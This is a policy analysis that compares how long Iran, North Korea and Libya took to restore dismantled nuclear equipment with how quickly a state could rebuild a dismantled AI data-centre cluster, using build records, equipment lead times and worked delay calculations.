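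In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the reactor's tubes. Iran had filled the first set with concrete, as the deal required, without telling the other parties about the spares. Tubes are only part of a reactor core, so the spares alone would not have let Iran restore the old design. But inspectors can verify that an item is unusable without ruling out that a spare exists.

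Iran never tested Samore's estimate that restoring the original reactor would take at least a few years. The other parties to the deal had promised to help it build a redesigned reactor instead, and Iran kept to the new design. The reactor was still under construction when the June 2025 attacks damaged it, according to the IAEA.

### Yongbyon and Libya

North Korea agreed in October 2007 to disable three plants at Yongbyon by the end of that year: a reactor that produced plutonium, a factory that made its fuel, and a reprocessing plant that separated plutonium from the used fuel. American technicians supervised the removal of parts, which North Korea kept on site. American officials wanted the plants disabled thoroughly enough that restarting them would take about a year. In June 2008 North Korea also blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

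On 14 April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it would leave the talks and restore the plants. Eleven days later it said that reprocessing had begun. It may have had a head start, because it had begun to reverse the disabling of the reprocessing plant during a dispute the previous autumn. By its own account, it had reprocessed all of its roughly 8,000 stored fuel rods by the end of August.

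The reactor stayed shut much longer. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and by early September satellite images showed steam coming from the building. North Korea had found another way to cool the reactor instead of rebuilding the cooling tower. The work took roughly five months from the announcement, although some of it may have started earlier, so most of the four-year pause was North Korea's choice.

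The one-year target therefore proved about right or somewhat optimistic for the reactor, but badly wrong for the reprocessing plant. North Korea needed only the reprocessing plant to get more plutonium, because the used fuel was still at Yongbyon. The disabling would have caused more delay if the fuel had left the country.

Libya gave up its equipment altogether. It announced in December 2003 that it would end its nuclear weapons programme, and in January 2004 American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents, including centrifuge parts, to Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A ship took hundreds of tonnes more in March, and Libya never rebuilt the programme.

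The Libyan result is weak evidence of how long the same step would have delayed Iran. Libya had bought most of its equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. It had never run an enrichment plant and could not make its own centrifuges. By 2015 Iran had been making centrifuges and running enrichment plants for years. If Iran had shipped its stored machines abroad, it could have replaced them as fast as its workshops could make new ones.

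### The dispute over a revived deal

In 2021 and 2022, as diplomats tried to revive the deal, whether to store or destroy centrifuges became a practical question. The Institute for Science and International Security wanted Iran's advanced centrifuges destroyed, and so did JINSA, a Washington group focused on American and Israeli security. In JINSA's February 2022 paper, Misztal and Ruhe also accepted shipping them abroad.

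By one count, Iran would have to put 3,068 machines into storage if the deal's original terms returned. Of these, 1,856 are advanced models with the combined capacity of about 8,000 IR-1s. These stored machines would have much more capacity than the 5,060 IR-1s that Iran would keep running.

Misztal and Ruhe then added up the time for each step of a breakout. Iran would take three weeks to reinstall everything, about 21 weeks to enrich the uranium and two weeks to reconfigure its cascades. They give the total as 6.5 months, or 4.8 months if Iran first completed the expansion it had announced. They seem to have counted four weeks to a month. In calendar months, the totals are 6.0 and 4.4.

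The breakout estimate allows three weeks for reinstallation, which is much faster than anything inspectors had seen. The advanced machines would fill about 11 cascades, and in 2021 Iran installed at most roughly two a month. At that rate, with the estimate's other figures unchanged, breakout would take about seven and a half months, or between eight and nine months if Iran also needed two months before the first cascade was ready.

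By the same figures, breakout would take about a year without the advanced machines, so destroying them would have restored the breakout time that American officials wanted in 2015. This calculation leaves out the older IR-1s still in Hall B, which would shorten the time somewhat, and assumes that Iran would not build replacements during the breakout. That assumption was fairly safe in 2022, when sabotage had cut Iran's production to several hundred advanced machines a year. But between late 2021 and early 2025, Iran installed about 3,500 a year on average. At that pace, it could replace all 1,856 in a little over six months.

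The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits*, also from February 2022, argued instead that Iran could dismantle and store the machines fairly easily and that the IAEA would "immediately detect" any attempt to reinstall them. Iran would keep the knowledge it had gained by running them, but the association expected this to affect the 12-month breakout time only slightly.

The last part of that argument is weak. The twelve-month estimate was based on Iran not using its advanced machines in a breakout, and by then American officials no longer believed it would hold them back. The point about knowledge is stronger, and it partly weakens the case for destruction. After destroying the better models, Iran would still have known how to build and run them, though it would have needed time and materials to replace them.

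Detection was the association's best argument, but it depended on Iran restoring the monitoring it had cut back a year earlier. The association acknowledged that Iran might withhold its recordings, leaving gaps in the record. If cameras and seals were working again, inspectors could warn governments early enough to leave them nearly the whole reinstallation and enrichment period to respond. Misztal and Ruhe themselves wrote that detection and response could become difficult when breakout took less than two months. By that standard, storage with good monitoring left enough time in 2022. They expected that time to shrink after January 2026, as the deal let Iran expand, and breakout to take three months or less by 2030.

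The case for destroying the centrifuges was strongest for anyone who doubted that the monitoring would last or that governments would act quickly on its findings. Both doubts were reasonable, because inspectors had watched Iran reinstall its IR-2m centrifuges a year earlier and nobody had stopped it.

### The explosion of April 2021

The explosion at the main Natanz plant on 11 April 2021 cut the power to the underground halls while the centrifuges were spinning. Two intelligence officials told The New York Times that Iran might need at least nine months to restore production.

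Ten days later the IAEA found Iran's new IR-2m and IR-4 cascades installed, and Iran was planning four more IR-4 cascades. Murphy (2021) notes in *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* that the agency did not specify how many of these machines were enriching, so they are better evidence of how fast Iran could install centrifuges than of how fast it recovered. Iran's recovery was nearly complete by late August, about four and a half months after the explosion.

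The store in Hall B probably explains much of why Iran recovered faster than the nine-month forecast. Iran could replace wrecked IR-1s with spares from the store, so it needed to make few if any new ones. The halls and much of their fixed equipment had also survived. The store was meant to limit Iran's enrichment capacity, but it also helped Iran restore that capacity after sabotage.

The July 2020 explosion at Iran's main assembly plant for advanced centrifuges held back Iran's expansion for more than a year. Destroying the plant delayed Iran more than destroying installed machines for which it had spares. Iran decided to build a replacement plant deep inside a mountain near Natanz, usually called Pickaxe Mountain.

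### The strikes of June 2025

The bombing of June 2025 hit both the enrichment plants and the centrifuge workshops. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* concluded that the bombing had "effectively destroyed" the enrichment programme. The institute's later *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* called the damage extensive and, in many cases, catastrophic.

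*June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports a think tank's estimate that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, which seems to be every machine Iran had installed. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimates that about 18,000 were operating in late May and another 3,930 advanced machines were installed but idle.

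Some of the idle machines may have survived. A shock or a sudden loss of power can wreck a spinning centrifuge, but a stationary one is less vulnerable. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran salvaged about three quarters of them, it could equip about 17 cascades, enough for a plant roughly the size of Fordow. Installing them would take six to eight months at Iran's previous rate of two or three cascades a month, after it had repaired or built a place to put them.

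Iran may also have machines that it never installed at a declared plant. Iran Watch calculates that Iran would have more than 1,300 spare advanced centrifuges if it had made 10 percent more than it installed between February 2021 and May 2025. The 10 percent is only an illustration, because inspectors were not monitoring the workshops in those years.

Estimates of the damage to Iran's programme differed widely:

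- A leaked preliminary American assessment put the setback at a few months, according to Salem (2025), in *Analyst*. The Defense Intelligence Agency had written it with "low confidence", as CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out.
- The arms control experts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis argued that Iran could still build a weapon in a year. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the attacks had set Iran back "many years". Both views appear in CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*.
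- American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the strikes, according to sources who spoke to the Reuters reporters Slattery, Landay and Banco.
- The institute gave no breakout estimate, for the first time in over 15 years. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) explained that any figure would rest on "unsubstantiated speculation" about which centrifuges had survived and still worked.

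Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Iran could be a year from building one bomb and still many years from restoring its earlier programme. It had 125 full-sized cascades in June 2025. Replacing them all at two or three a month would take three and a half to five years, even if Iran's workshops were intact.

The American estimates imply that the bombing added three to nine months to the time Iran would need for a bomb. That delay is small for the loss of about 20,000 centrifuges, probably because Iran's enriched uranium survived. Iran Watch considers a secret plant with 1,566 advanced centrifuges, about a tenth of the advanced machines Iran had installed. The plant would need about a month to enrich enough uranium for five bombs if it started with Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, and two years and nine months if it started with natural uranium. Neither figure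 includes the time to build the plant and install the machines.

After the bombing, Iran, like North Korea in 2009, had lost the use of much of its equipment but still had a stock of material that needed little further processing. The bombing would have caused a much longer delay if Iran had also lost its highly enriched uranium.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, concentrating on sites connected with building the weapon itself rather than on enrichment. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Institute for Science and International Security found little new damage to the enrichment plants in satellite images. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant on 3 March. The Institute's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that the Karaj centrifuge workshop was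 also hit again.

In early May, after two months of war, the American estimate was still nine months to a year. Slattery and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of targets. Some analysts also thought few major nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely. Brewer told Slattery and colleagues that Iran's nuclear material was probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs.

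The true delay may be longer, because Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told the same reporters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He was talking about Iran's ability to build a working bomb. The argument applies less clearly to enrichment, on which many more Iranians have worked for much longer.

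More centrifuges may also have survived than it seemed in 2025. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, July 2026) reported that Israeli intelligence had concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after the June 2025 war. Ynet's *Israel believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to deeply buried mountain tunnels* reports that Albright called such a move likely, and gives expert estimates of the site's depth as 90 to 137 metres. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) found that building work there had increased.

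This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Satellite images can show trucks and construction but not what is inside a tunnel, and the Israeli claim became public while President Trump was saying that the United States might soon strike the site. The claim is also somewhat at odds with the Israeli commission's "many years". If Iran has even 2,000 working advanced centrifuges, it has enough for 11 cascades and would not have to restart its factories before enriching again.

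Lewis had suggested in June 2025 that Iran would value "stealth, not speed". He told Salem that the workshops the United States bombed were mostly empty, because Iran had already moved their contents to an underground complex near Natanz. A government that expects more air strikes has good reason to rebuild slowly and in secret. Its recovery time would then depend on both how much risk it was willing to take and how fast it could install machines.

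By August 2026, officials and experts said the strikes had significantly slowed Iran's programme but not eliminated it, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said, "The capability is largely still there."

### What inspectors cannot check

The IAEA's board asked in November 2025 for regular reports on Iran's centrifuge inventory, but the agency has had no inventory to report.

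The IAEA's latest figures for uranium also date from June 2025. The agency estimates that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the bombing began, including 441 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified almost all of the 60 percent material before the attacks but have not been able to verify any of it since.

The Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kilograms of it may remain buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet. Iran could build a first bomb sooner than these locations suggest if it has moved some of the material, because it would not have to dig that portion out.

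Inspectors had planned to visit Iran's newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Diplomats have told Reuters they believe the plant is in the tunnels there, but the IAEA cannot confirm this and does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Iran says the plant was attacked but has not said how badly it was damaged.

The agency could tell its members somewhat more than it does. The Institute for Science and International Security complains that the agency does not report what it observes at known centrifuge workshops, and wants it to describe any recovery of equipment from the bombed sites. Reports on recovery would rely on satellite images, so they might show that Iran was digging but not whether the machines it dug out still worked.

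## Taking apart and rebuilding an AI cluster

The 2015 deal let Iran keep its main production hall at Natanz and much of the fixed equipment in it, so restarting the plant mostly meant bringing centrifuges back and connecting them. An agreement to dismantle AI clusters could have the same weakness. It would probably target the chips, and many people expect that chips take weeks to install while power supplies and buildings take years. If so, an owner who gives up only the chips keeps the parts of the cluster that take longest to replace.

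### From the chip to the grid connection

AI clusters in 2024 typically had eight chips in each server, a flat metal case that slides into a rack. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, counts 12,500 servers for the 100,000 chips in Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Newer Nvidia systems put 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack. To remove chips, workers would take out whole servers or racks, much as Iran's workers took out whole centrifuges. They would disconnect a rack's power, network and coolant lines and wheel it away. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes individual Nvidia H100 chips as portable enough to smuggle.

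Switches and cables link the chips, as pipework links the centrifuges in a cascade. Without them, each server still runs, but the servers cannot work together on one training run. Lockwood notes that the switches nearest the servers in Memphis stand in their own racks. An owner could therefore give up every server and keep most of the network, unless the agreement listed the network separately. If each chip has its own network link, as is usual, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs at least 100,000 cables.

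The cooling system carries heat from the racks to chillers or large fans outside. Its nearest counterpart in Iran's plants is the vacuum pumps, because the centrifuges cannot run without them, just as the computers cannot run without cooling. The power equipment includes transformers, batteries and often on-site gas turbines. Iran's frequency inverters and cabling did a similar job on a much smaller scale.

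Power equipment is also the hardest part to buy quickly. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), found that buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five. Large turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028.

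| Layer | Centrifuge counterpart | What removal involves | Time to install | Can the owner buy it quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and racks | Centrifuges | Unplugging the racks and wheeling them out | Two to three months for about 100,000 chips | Only with access to the few suppliers |
| Switches and cables | Pipework | Unplugging cables and removing switch racks | Included in the two to three months | Probably |
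| Cooling | Vacuum pumps | Draining pipes and lifting out chillers | Under six months for 200 megawatts | Probably |
| Power equipment | Inverters and cabling | Disconnecting and lifting out heavy units | One to two years to obtain on-site generation, less if rented | Not the large units |
| Building | Production hall | Demolition or conversion to another use | About a year if new, months if converted | Sometimes, as an empty factory or warehouse |
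| Grid connection | None in the deal | Disconnection by the utility | Often years | No |

The installation times come from build records and industry estimates. Most entries in the removal column are inferred from how the equipment fits together, because nobody has yet dismantled a large AI cluster under an agreement. The two entries marked "probably" are also inferences.

### Build records from 2024 to 2026

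xAI brought Colossus online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, according to Fortune (2024), with 100,000 H100s. Musk said the work had taken 122 days from start to finish. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company says it had been told to expect 24 months. NVIDIA adds a more useful figure: training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. If training began at the end of the 122 days, xAI spent more than 100 of them preparing the building, a former appliance factory, and only the last three weeks or so bringing in enough racks to start.

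The more recent records come from Colossus 2, a larger xAI site in the same city. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale that June, gives 91 days for the site's first 110,000 chips and 64 days for the next 110,000. At 72 chips to a rack, the second batch works out to about 24 racks a day.

SpaceX does not state when either count begins, and satellite images suggest a much longer project. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres from such images. Its *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first working cluster to about 19 October, almost eight months later. Counting back 91 days from 19 October gives 20 July. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) cites a post by Musk showing that some racks were already in place in July, so SpaceX probably started the 91-day count when the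 racks arrived. If so, preparing the site took about five months and filling it took three.

The images also suggest that the racks and cooling were ready before the power supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers at the site as of 22 August, enough to cool about 110,000 chips. On 8 September several of the gas turbines meant to power the site were in place but not fully connected. By 19 October they looked connected, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster to that day.

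OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is a second example of how long it takes to go from delivery to training. The cloud company Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and OpenAI announced in July that it had begun early training runs on them, so the gap was less than two months and may have been only a few weeks. Construction took longer. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, builders started the first two buildings in September 2024 and had them operating 12 months later, with thousands of people working around the clock. Cleanview had not measured a faster project.

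Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Abilene was running about 100,000 chips by December 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the site still had about 200 megawatts running on 22 April 2026, roughly the same as in December, and moves the expected completion of the last two buildings from July to November. By then the site had reached 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI does not say what caused the delay, which could have been power, construction or late chips.

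The table converts these records into installation rates.

| Site and stage | Chips added | Period | Chips a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first stage, 2024 | 100,000 | 122 days, including the factory conversion | 25,000 | Company figures |
| Colossus, second stage | 100,000 | 92 days | 33,000 | Company figures |
| Colossus 2, first stage, 2025 | 110,000 | 91 days | 37,000 | Company figures |
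| Abilene, 2025 | 100,000 | About six months | 17,000 | Outside estimate |
| Colossus 2, second stage, 2026 | 110,000 | 64 days | 52,000 | Company figures |
| Colossus 2, third stage, 2026 | At least 220,000 | About ten weeks | 95,000 | Inferred from cooling and power equipment |

The last figure is the least certain. Epoch AI puts the site at 490 megawatts on 6 April 2026 and 946 megawatts on 15 June, but satellite images don't show the chips. Epoch AI infers their number from the cooling and power equipment outside and from SpaceX's stated plans. The January image already shows more cooling equipment under construction, so work on this stage began before April, and the true rate was probably lower than 95,000 a month.

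Even so, xAI filled the second stage of Colossus 2 about 60 percent faster than the second stage of Colossus, and with more powerful chips. Iran showed no comparable gain in the number of cascades it installed each month. xAI was working openly and had a supplier eager to sell to it, while Iran had to cope with sabotage and import restrictions.

### Is power really the slowest part?

The power supply and the building usually determine how long a new site in the United States takes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the typical time from project approval to running chips, excluding earlier planning, is 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. They attribute most of the delay to grid connections, and note that the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of two to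 two and a half years from land clearing to one gigawatt. Epoch AI also found a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction.

Much less direct evidence covers the last stage, after the building is finished. When Epoch AI cannot observe this stage, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. For one planned Texas campus, it instead adds six months after construction for commissioning and installation. Because both numbers are assumptions, they cannot confirm that installing racks takes weeks. The company records are better evidence, and they show the first training run starting within weeks of the first racks and about 100,000 chips going in over two to three months. An estimate of weeks is therefore right for a first working part of the cluster but too short for all of it.

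The slow part also doesn't always take years. xAI avoided most of the wait by converting existing buildings and bringing in its own power. For Colossus 2, it bought a closed power plant across the state border in Mississippi, rented gas turbines, and got permission to run them for up to 12 months without a permit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that xAI took six months from buying the warehouse to having 200 megawatts of cooling, compared with 15 months for the Abilene partners.

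Few others could have done the same at that moment, because xAI was already using about 400 of the roughly 600 megawatts of turbines that its rental supplier owned. Industrial sites offer another shortcut, because some already have a large power supply. Epoch AI expects the planned OpenAI data centre at Lordstown, Ohio, to use an existing factory's substation.

So a government that had lost an entire data centre might need anything from about six months to several years to build another, depending on what buildings and generators it could take over. If it had lost only the chips and could get them back, it would need a few months at most to refill the hall. The expectation is correct in that sense, because removing only the chips leaves in place the parts that take longest to rebuild.

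But the answer is the opposite for a country that cannot replace its chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, and that in 2025 it made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States. If an agreement required China to destroy its imported chips or send them abroad, the chips would become the slowest part to replace, and its empty halls would not help much. If the chips were stored in China instead, it could refill the halls about as fast as its crews could work. Whether chips are stored or destroyed therefore matters most where new ones are hardest to get, as it did for Iran's centrifuges when sabotage had stopped its factories.

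Negotiators could lengthen the delay by also requiring the removal of power and cooling equipment, as the deal did with the cabling and pumps in parts of Fordow. Brookings points out that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Owners would strongly resist this, because although IT equipment, mostly chips, makes up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, the power supply determines when the centre starts to earn money. By the Carnegie estimate, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life. Removing the transformers would also prevent the owner from putting the hall to some permitted use while the chips were gone.

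### Twitter's Sacramento servers

No one has published a record of a large AI cluster being moved and restarted, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of computers. In December 2022, two months after buying Twitter, Elon Musk wanted to move its servers from Sacramento, California, to a cheaper site in Portland, Oregon. Business Insider (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that managers told him on 22 December that the move would take six to nine months. He demanded that they do it in 90 days, and on Christmas Eve he began moving servers himself.

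In the biography passage quoted by Gruber (2023), a Twitter employee at the site told Musk that he would need contractors to lift the floor panels with suction cups. Others would then have to go underneath to disconnect the electric cables and the rods that braced the racks against earthquakes. Musk instead pried up the floor with a borrowed pocket knife and crawled under it. Twitter had stopped using the site by the end of the year, about a week after he started. Accounts differ on the scale, with Futurism mentioning more than 700 servers and Gruber referring to thousands.

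Moving so fast caused problems for Twitter. Days after staff disconnected Sacramento, an outage of several hours affected more than 10,000 American users. People familiar with Twitter's systems thought Sacramento could have provided backup, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Musk said he had believed the data centres were redundant, but many functions turned out to be hard-coded to Sacramento. He called the result "quite catastrophic" and said the company had rushed to restore what it had lost.

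Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally* notes that press reports on Christmas Eve had already quoted former Twitter employees on the hard-coded references and on how much work a clean exit would take. Some of the knowledge Twitter needed for a safe move had left the company.

Twitter's Sacramento move is good evidence that an owner can empty a data hall much faster than its engineers advise, but it is weaker evidence about rebuilding an AI cluster. Twitter's servers mostly handled separate requests, so the remaining sites could keep the service running, though badly, while Sacramento's machines were on trucks. A training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so a half-connected AI cluster can run only smaller jobs.

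By June 2023, Tesla, another of Musk's companies, had taken space in the data centre that Twitter left when its lease expired (The Real Deal, 2023). Musk had called Sacramento "possibly the worst place to have a data center" only the previous December (Woo and Peterson, *After Elon Musk Bashes Sacramento Data Centers, Tesla Gets One*). An empty hall with power and cooling is attractive even to someone who dislikes its location.

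### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

The largest known relocation of computing equipment followed China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised computers that make guesses, called hashes. Outsiders can therefore measure the network's total capacity in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second.

Bitcoin mining lost at least half its capacity when China banned it in 2021, and regained it in about six months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining electricity update* (2022) reports that capacity fell to 57.5 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021. It had recovered to 193.6 by 21 December, almost its level before the ban, and reached a record 248.1 in February 2022. Forkast, using figures from Blockchain.com, reports a smaller fall, from 180.7 in May to 84.8 on 3 July, but the same recovery time. The low points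 may differ because one source averages over more days than the other.

It is harder to tell how much of the recovery came from machines that moved. Rauchs, of the same Cambridge centre, reported that the American share of global mining rose from 16.8 percent in April to 35.4 percent in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1. Much of these increases came from the fall in the global total. After the 53 percent fall that Forkast reported, the American share would have been about 36 percent even if the United States had added no machines. Capacity was already recovering by August, so the United States must have gained some machines, though far fewer than the doubled share suggests.

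Part of the recovery also came from miners inside China who resumed work in secret. Between September 2021 and January 2022, China had 21 percent of global capacity, second only to the United States. Applied to the December total, that share is about 41 exahashes per second. If the ban had shut down all Chinese mining by late June, covert mining would account for about 30 percent of the recovery, and those machines may never have left the country. New machines supplied some of the rest, because the record capacity in February 2022 was higher than any level before the ban. Bitcoin Magazine cites a report that judged the migration largely complete by the end of 2021, because mining difficulty, which the network adjusts to its capacity, had increased nine times in a row.

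Mining machines are much easier to move than AI racks. Each works by itself and needs little more than electricity, a basic internet connection and moving air, so an owner can start earning as soon as the first one is plugged in. An AI cluster would also need its fast network and, for current chips, liquid cooling. But the miners' owners had to find new sites and power contracts abroad, while a government putting stored chips back into their old hall would already have both. Six months is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for rebuilding an AI cluster. The episode shows that owners can find power for a large amount of displaced equipment within months if they can spread it over many sites. It also shows that a ban without close inspection can leave a lot of the equipment running.

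### What storage would add

The build records describe new equipment. Stored equipment would have been disconnected, moved and left idle. There seem to be no published measurements of how much time this adds to rebuilding, so the estimates that follow are inferences.

Some equipment would break. Workers would have to drain liquid-cooled racks before moving them and refill them afterwards, and any damaged coupling could leak onto expensive electronics. As with Iran's centrifuges, the damage would be worse if the owner had dismantled the equipment in a hurry. Breakage would mainly make the rebuilt cluster smaller, and would delay the restart less. If 5 percent of the servers failed, the owner could start with the other 95 percent and repair the failed ones later.

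Re-cabling would probably add little time, because crews have to connect new racks too, and the two to three months for 100,000 chips already include that work. Reconnecting the old racks could even be faster if the cables stayed in the hall with their labels on. If workers had cut the cables or mixed them up, the owner would need a great many new ones, though of ordinary types.

Fault-finding could take longer. In a large run the chips work in step, so one bad cable or failing chip can slow or stop all of them, and engineers have to find such faults before the run is stable. NVIDIA's 19 days cover only the time until some training began. Lockwood mentions rumours that the four halls of Colossus, with 25,000 chips each, were not designed to run as a single system. If that is true, the first training run may have used at most a quarter of the chips. At Colossus 2 the first racks were in place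 in July 2025, but in September Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that full-scale training would not begin until early 2026. Part of that gap was the wait for power and more chips. Still, estimates of rebuilding time should allow for weeks or months between the first successful job and a stable run on the whole cluster. Old hardware with unknown damage would tend to lengthen that period.

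The effect of losing staff depends on what else the agreement allows. Iran kept 5,060 centrifuges running, so its operators stayed in practice. If smaller AI clusters remained legal, skilled engineers would keep working in them, and the owner could hire them back. They would know how to run a cluster in general but might not know the one in storage. Twitter had difficulties because it lacked this kind of local knowledge about which functions depended on which building. An owner who expected to rebuild could preserve much of that knowledge at very little cost by keeping good records.

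## Calculating the delay from dismantling a cluster

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how long a state would need to build covert AI data centres under various conditions. The time an owner would need to reinstall a dismantled cluster is easier to estimate, because the build records show how fast the hardware was first installed and the rest is mostly arithmetic.

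### A hypothetical training run

Suppose a prohibited training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, or 300,000 chip-months, where a chip-month is one chip running for one month. An agreement has put all the chips into storage, but the owner breaks it and reinstalls 25,000 chips a month, about the rate at which xAI built the first stage of Colossus. These figures are hypothetical, but the calculation is the same as the earlier one for Iran's centrifuges, with chips in place of enrichment capacity.

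Reinstallation takes four months. If training can use the chips as they arrive, an average of 50,000 run over those four months and do 200,000 chip-months of work. The full cluster does the remaining 100,000 chip-months in one more month. The run ends after five months instead of three, a delay of two months.

If training has to wait for the full cluster, the run starts after four months and ends after seven, so the delay is four months.

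So if the owner reinstalls a whole cluster at a steady rate, any run that would take at least half the reinstallation time on the full cluster is delayed by between half the reinstallation time and all of it. A six-month run would therefore also finish two to four months late. A shorter run that uses chips as they arrive ends before the last ones are back, and its delay shrinks towards zero as the run gets shorter. A two-week run would finish about a month and a half late, and a one-day run about two weeks late.

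Which end of the range applies depends on how flexible training is. Engineers save the state of a run at intervals, so in principle they can stop it and resume on more chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, goes further and assumes that developers will be able to train a large model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic about verification and is not a forecast. A government that wants to know how much time it can count on should probably be pessimistic too, and use the low end.

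An owner that has to fix the size of the run in advance can still start before every chip has been reinstalled. At 25,000 chips a month, this saves almost no time. But if reinstallation took a year, the owner could start with half the cluster after six months and finish after twelve, rather than wait for the whole cluster and finish after fifteen.

Dismantling only part of a cluster causes much less delay than dismantling all of it, because the remaining chips can work on the run from the first day. Iran had to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges. If the owner of the hypothetical cluster likewise removed two thirds of its chips, it would need 2.7 months to reinstall them, and the delay could be as short as 0.9 months, less than half of the minimum delay from removing them all.

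### Changing what the owner has to replace

The worked example assumes that the hall is ready and only the racks are missing. At the rates xAI reported for its later stages, 100,000 chips would take two to three months to install rather than four. If reinstallation takes two to four months, the delay is one to four months.

If the owner also had to remove the network and cooling, crews would need to restore them before any chips could run. A reasonable upper figure for this wait is 150 days, Epoch AI's default time between a finished roof and first operation. That is probably too long because it includes installing the first racks, although Epoch AI uses a later date when cooling or power is still missing after 150 days. The lower figure of two months is a guess at how fast crews could reconnect stored equipment.

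Heavy power equipment can be moved quickly. In March 2012, crews in a US government trial took apart spare transformers in St. Louis, drove them 800 miles to a substation near Houston and had them running within six days, according to Windpower Engineering's *Rapid recovery transformer ready in days, not weeks*. These transformers were designed for easy transport, though, and DHS S&T's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)* says conventional methods take two months or more. A data centre would have several ordinary transformers, so its owner should expect to need months rather than days.

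Replacing power equipment that no longer exists takes far longer. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* puts the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 44 weeks for switchgear, which routes power and isolates faults, and 143 weeks for the transformers that connect generators to the grid. Some suppliers have sold nearly all their output through 2028, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, so the wait for switchgear may now be longer.

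An owner that can still buy chips can easily replace destroyed ones. Nvidia delivers more than 1,000 racks a week, according to Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*. At 72 chips per rack, it delivers enough chips for the hypothetical cluster in about ten days. But other customers would be waiting too, and new chips take time to start work. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a three-month lag between sale and operation.

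An owner that cannot buy from Nvidia might have to rely on a smaller supplier, such as Huawei. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 132,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. If the hypothetical run used H100s, Huawei at that rate would have needed a little over two months to replace their computing power with its whole output, or nine months with a quarter of it.

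The table gives ranges in months for the same 100,000-chip, three-month run. The low figures assume that some crews install racks while others restore the hall, and that training uses chips as they arrive. The high figures assume neither, except in the row for new power equipment, where the owner would have plenty of time to install the racks during the wait.

| What the owner has to restore | Wait before chips can run | Time to install or obtain 100,000 chips | Delay to the run | Input that drives the result |
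|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored racks only | None | 2–4 | 1–4 | Installation rate |
| Stored racks, network and cooling | 2–5 | 2–4 | 2–9 | Time to fit out the hall |
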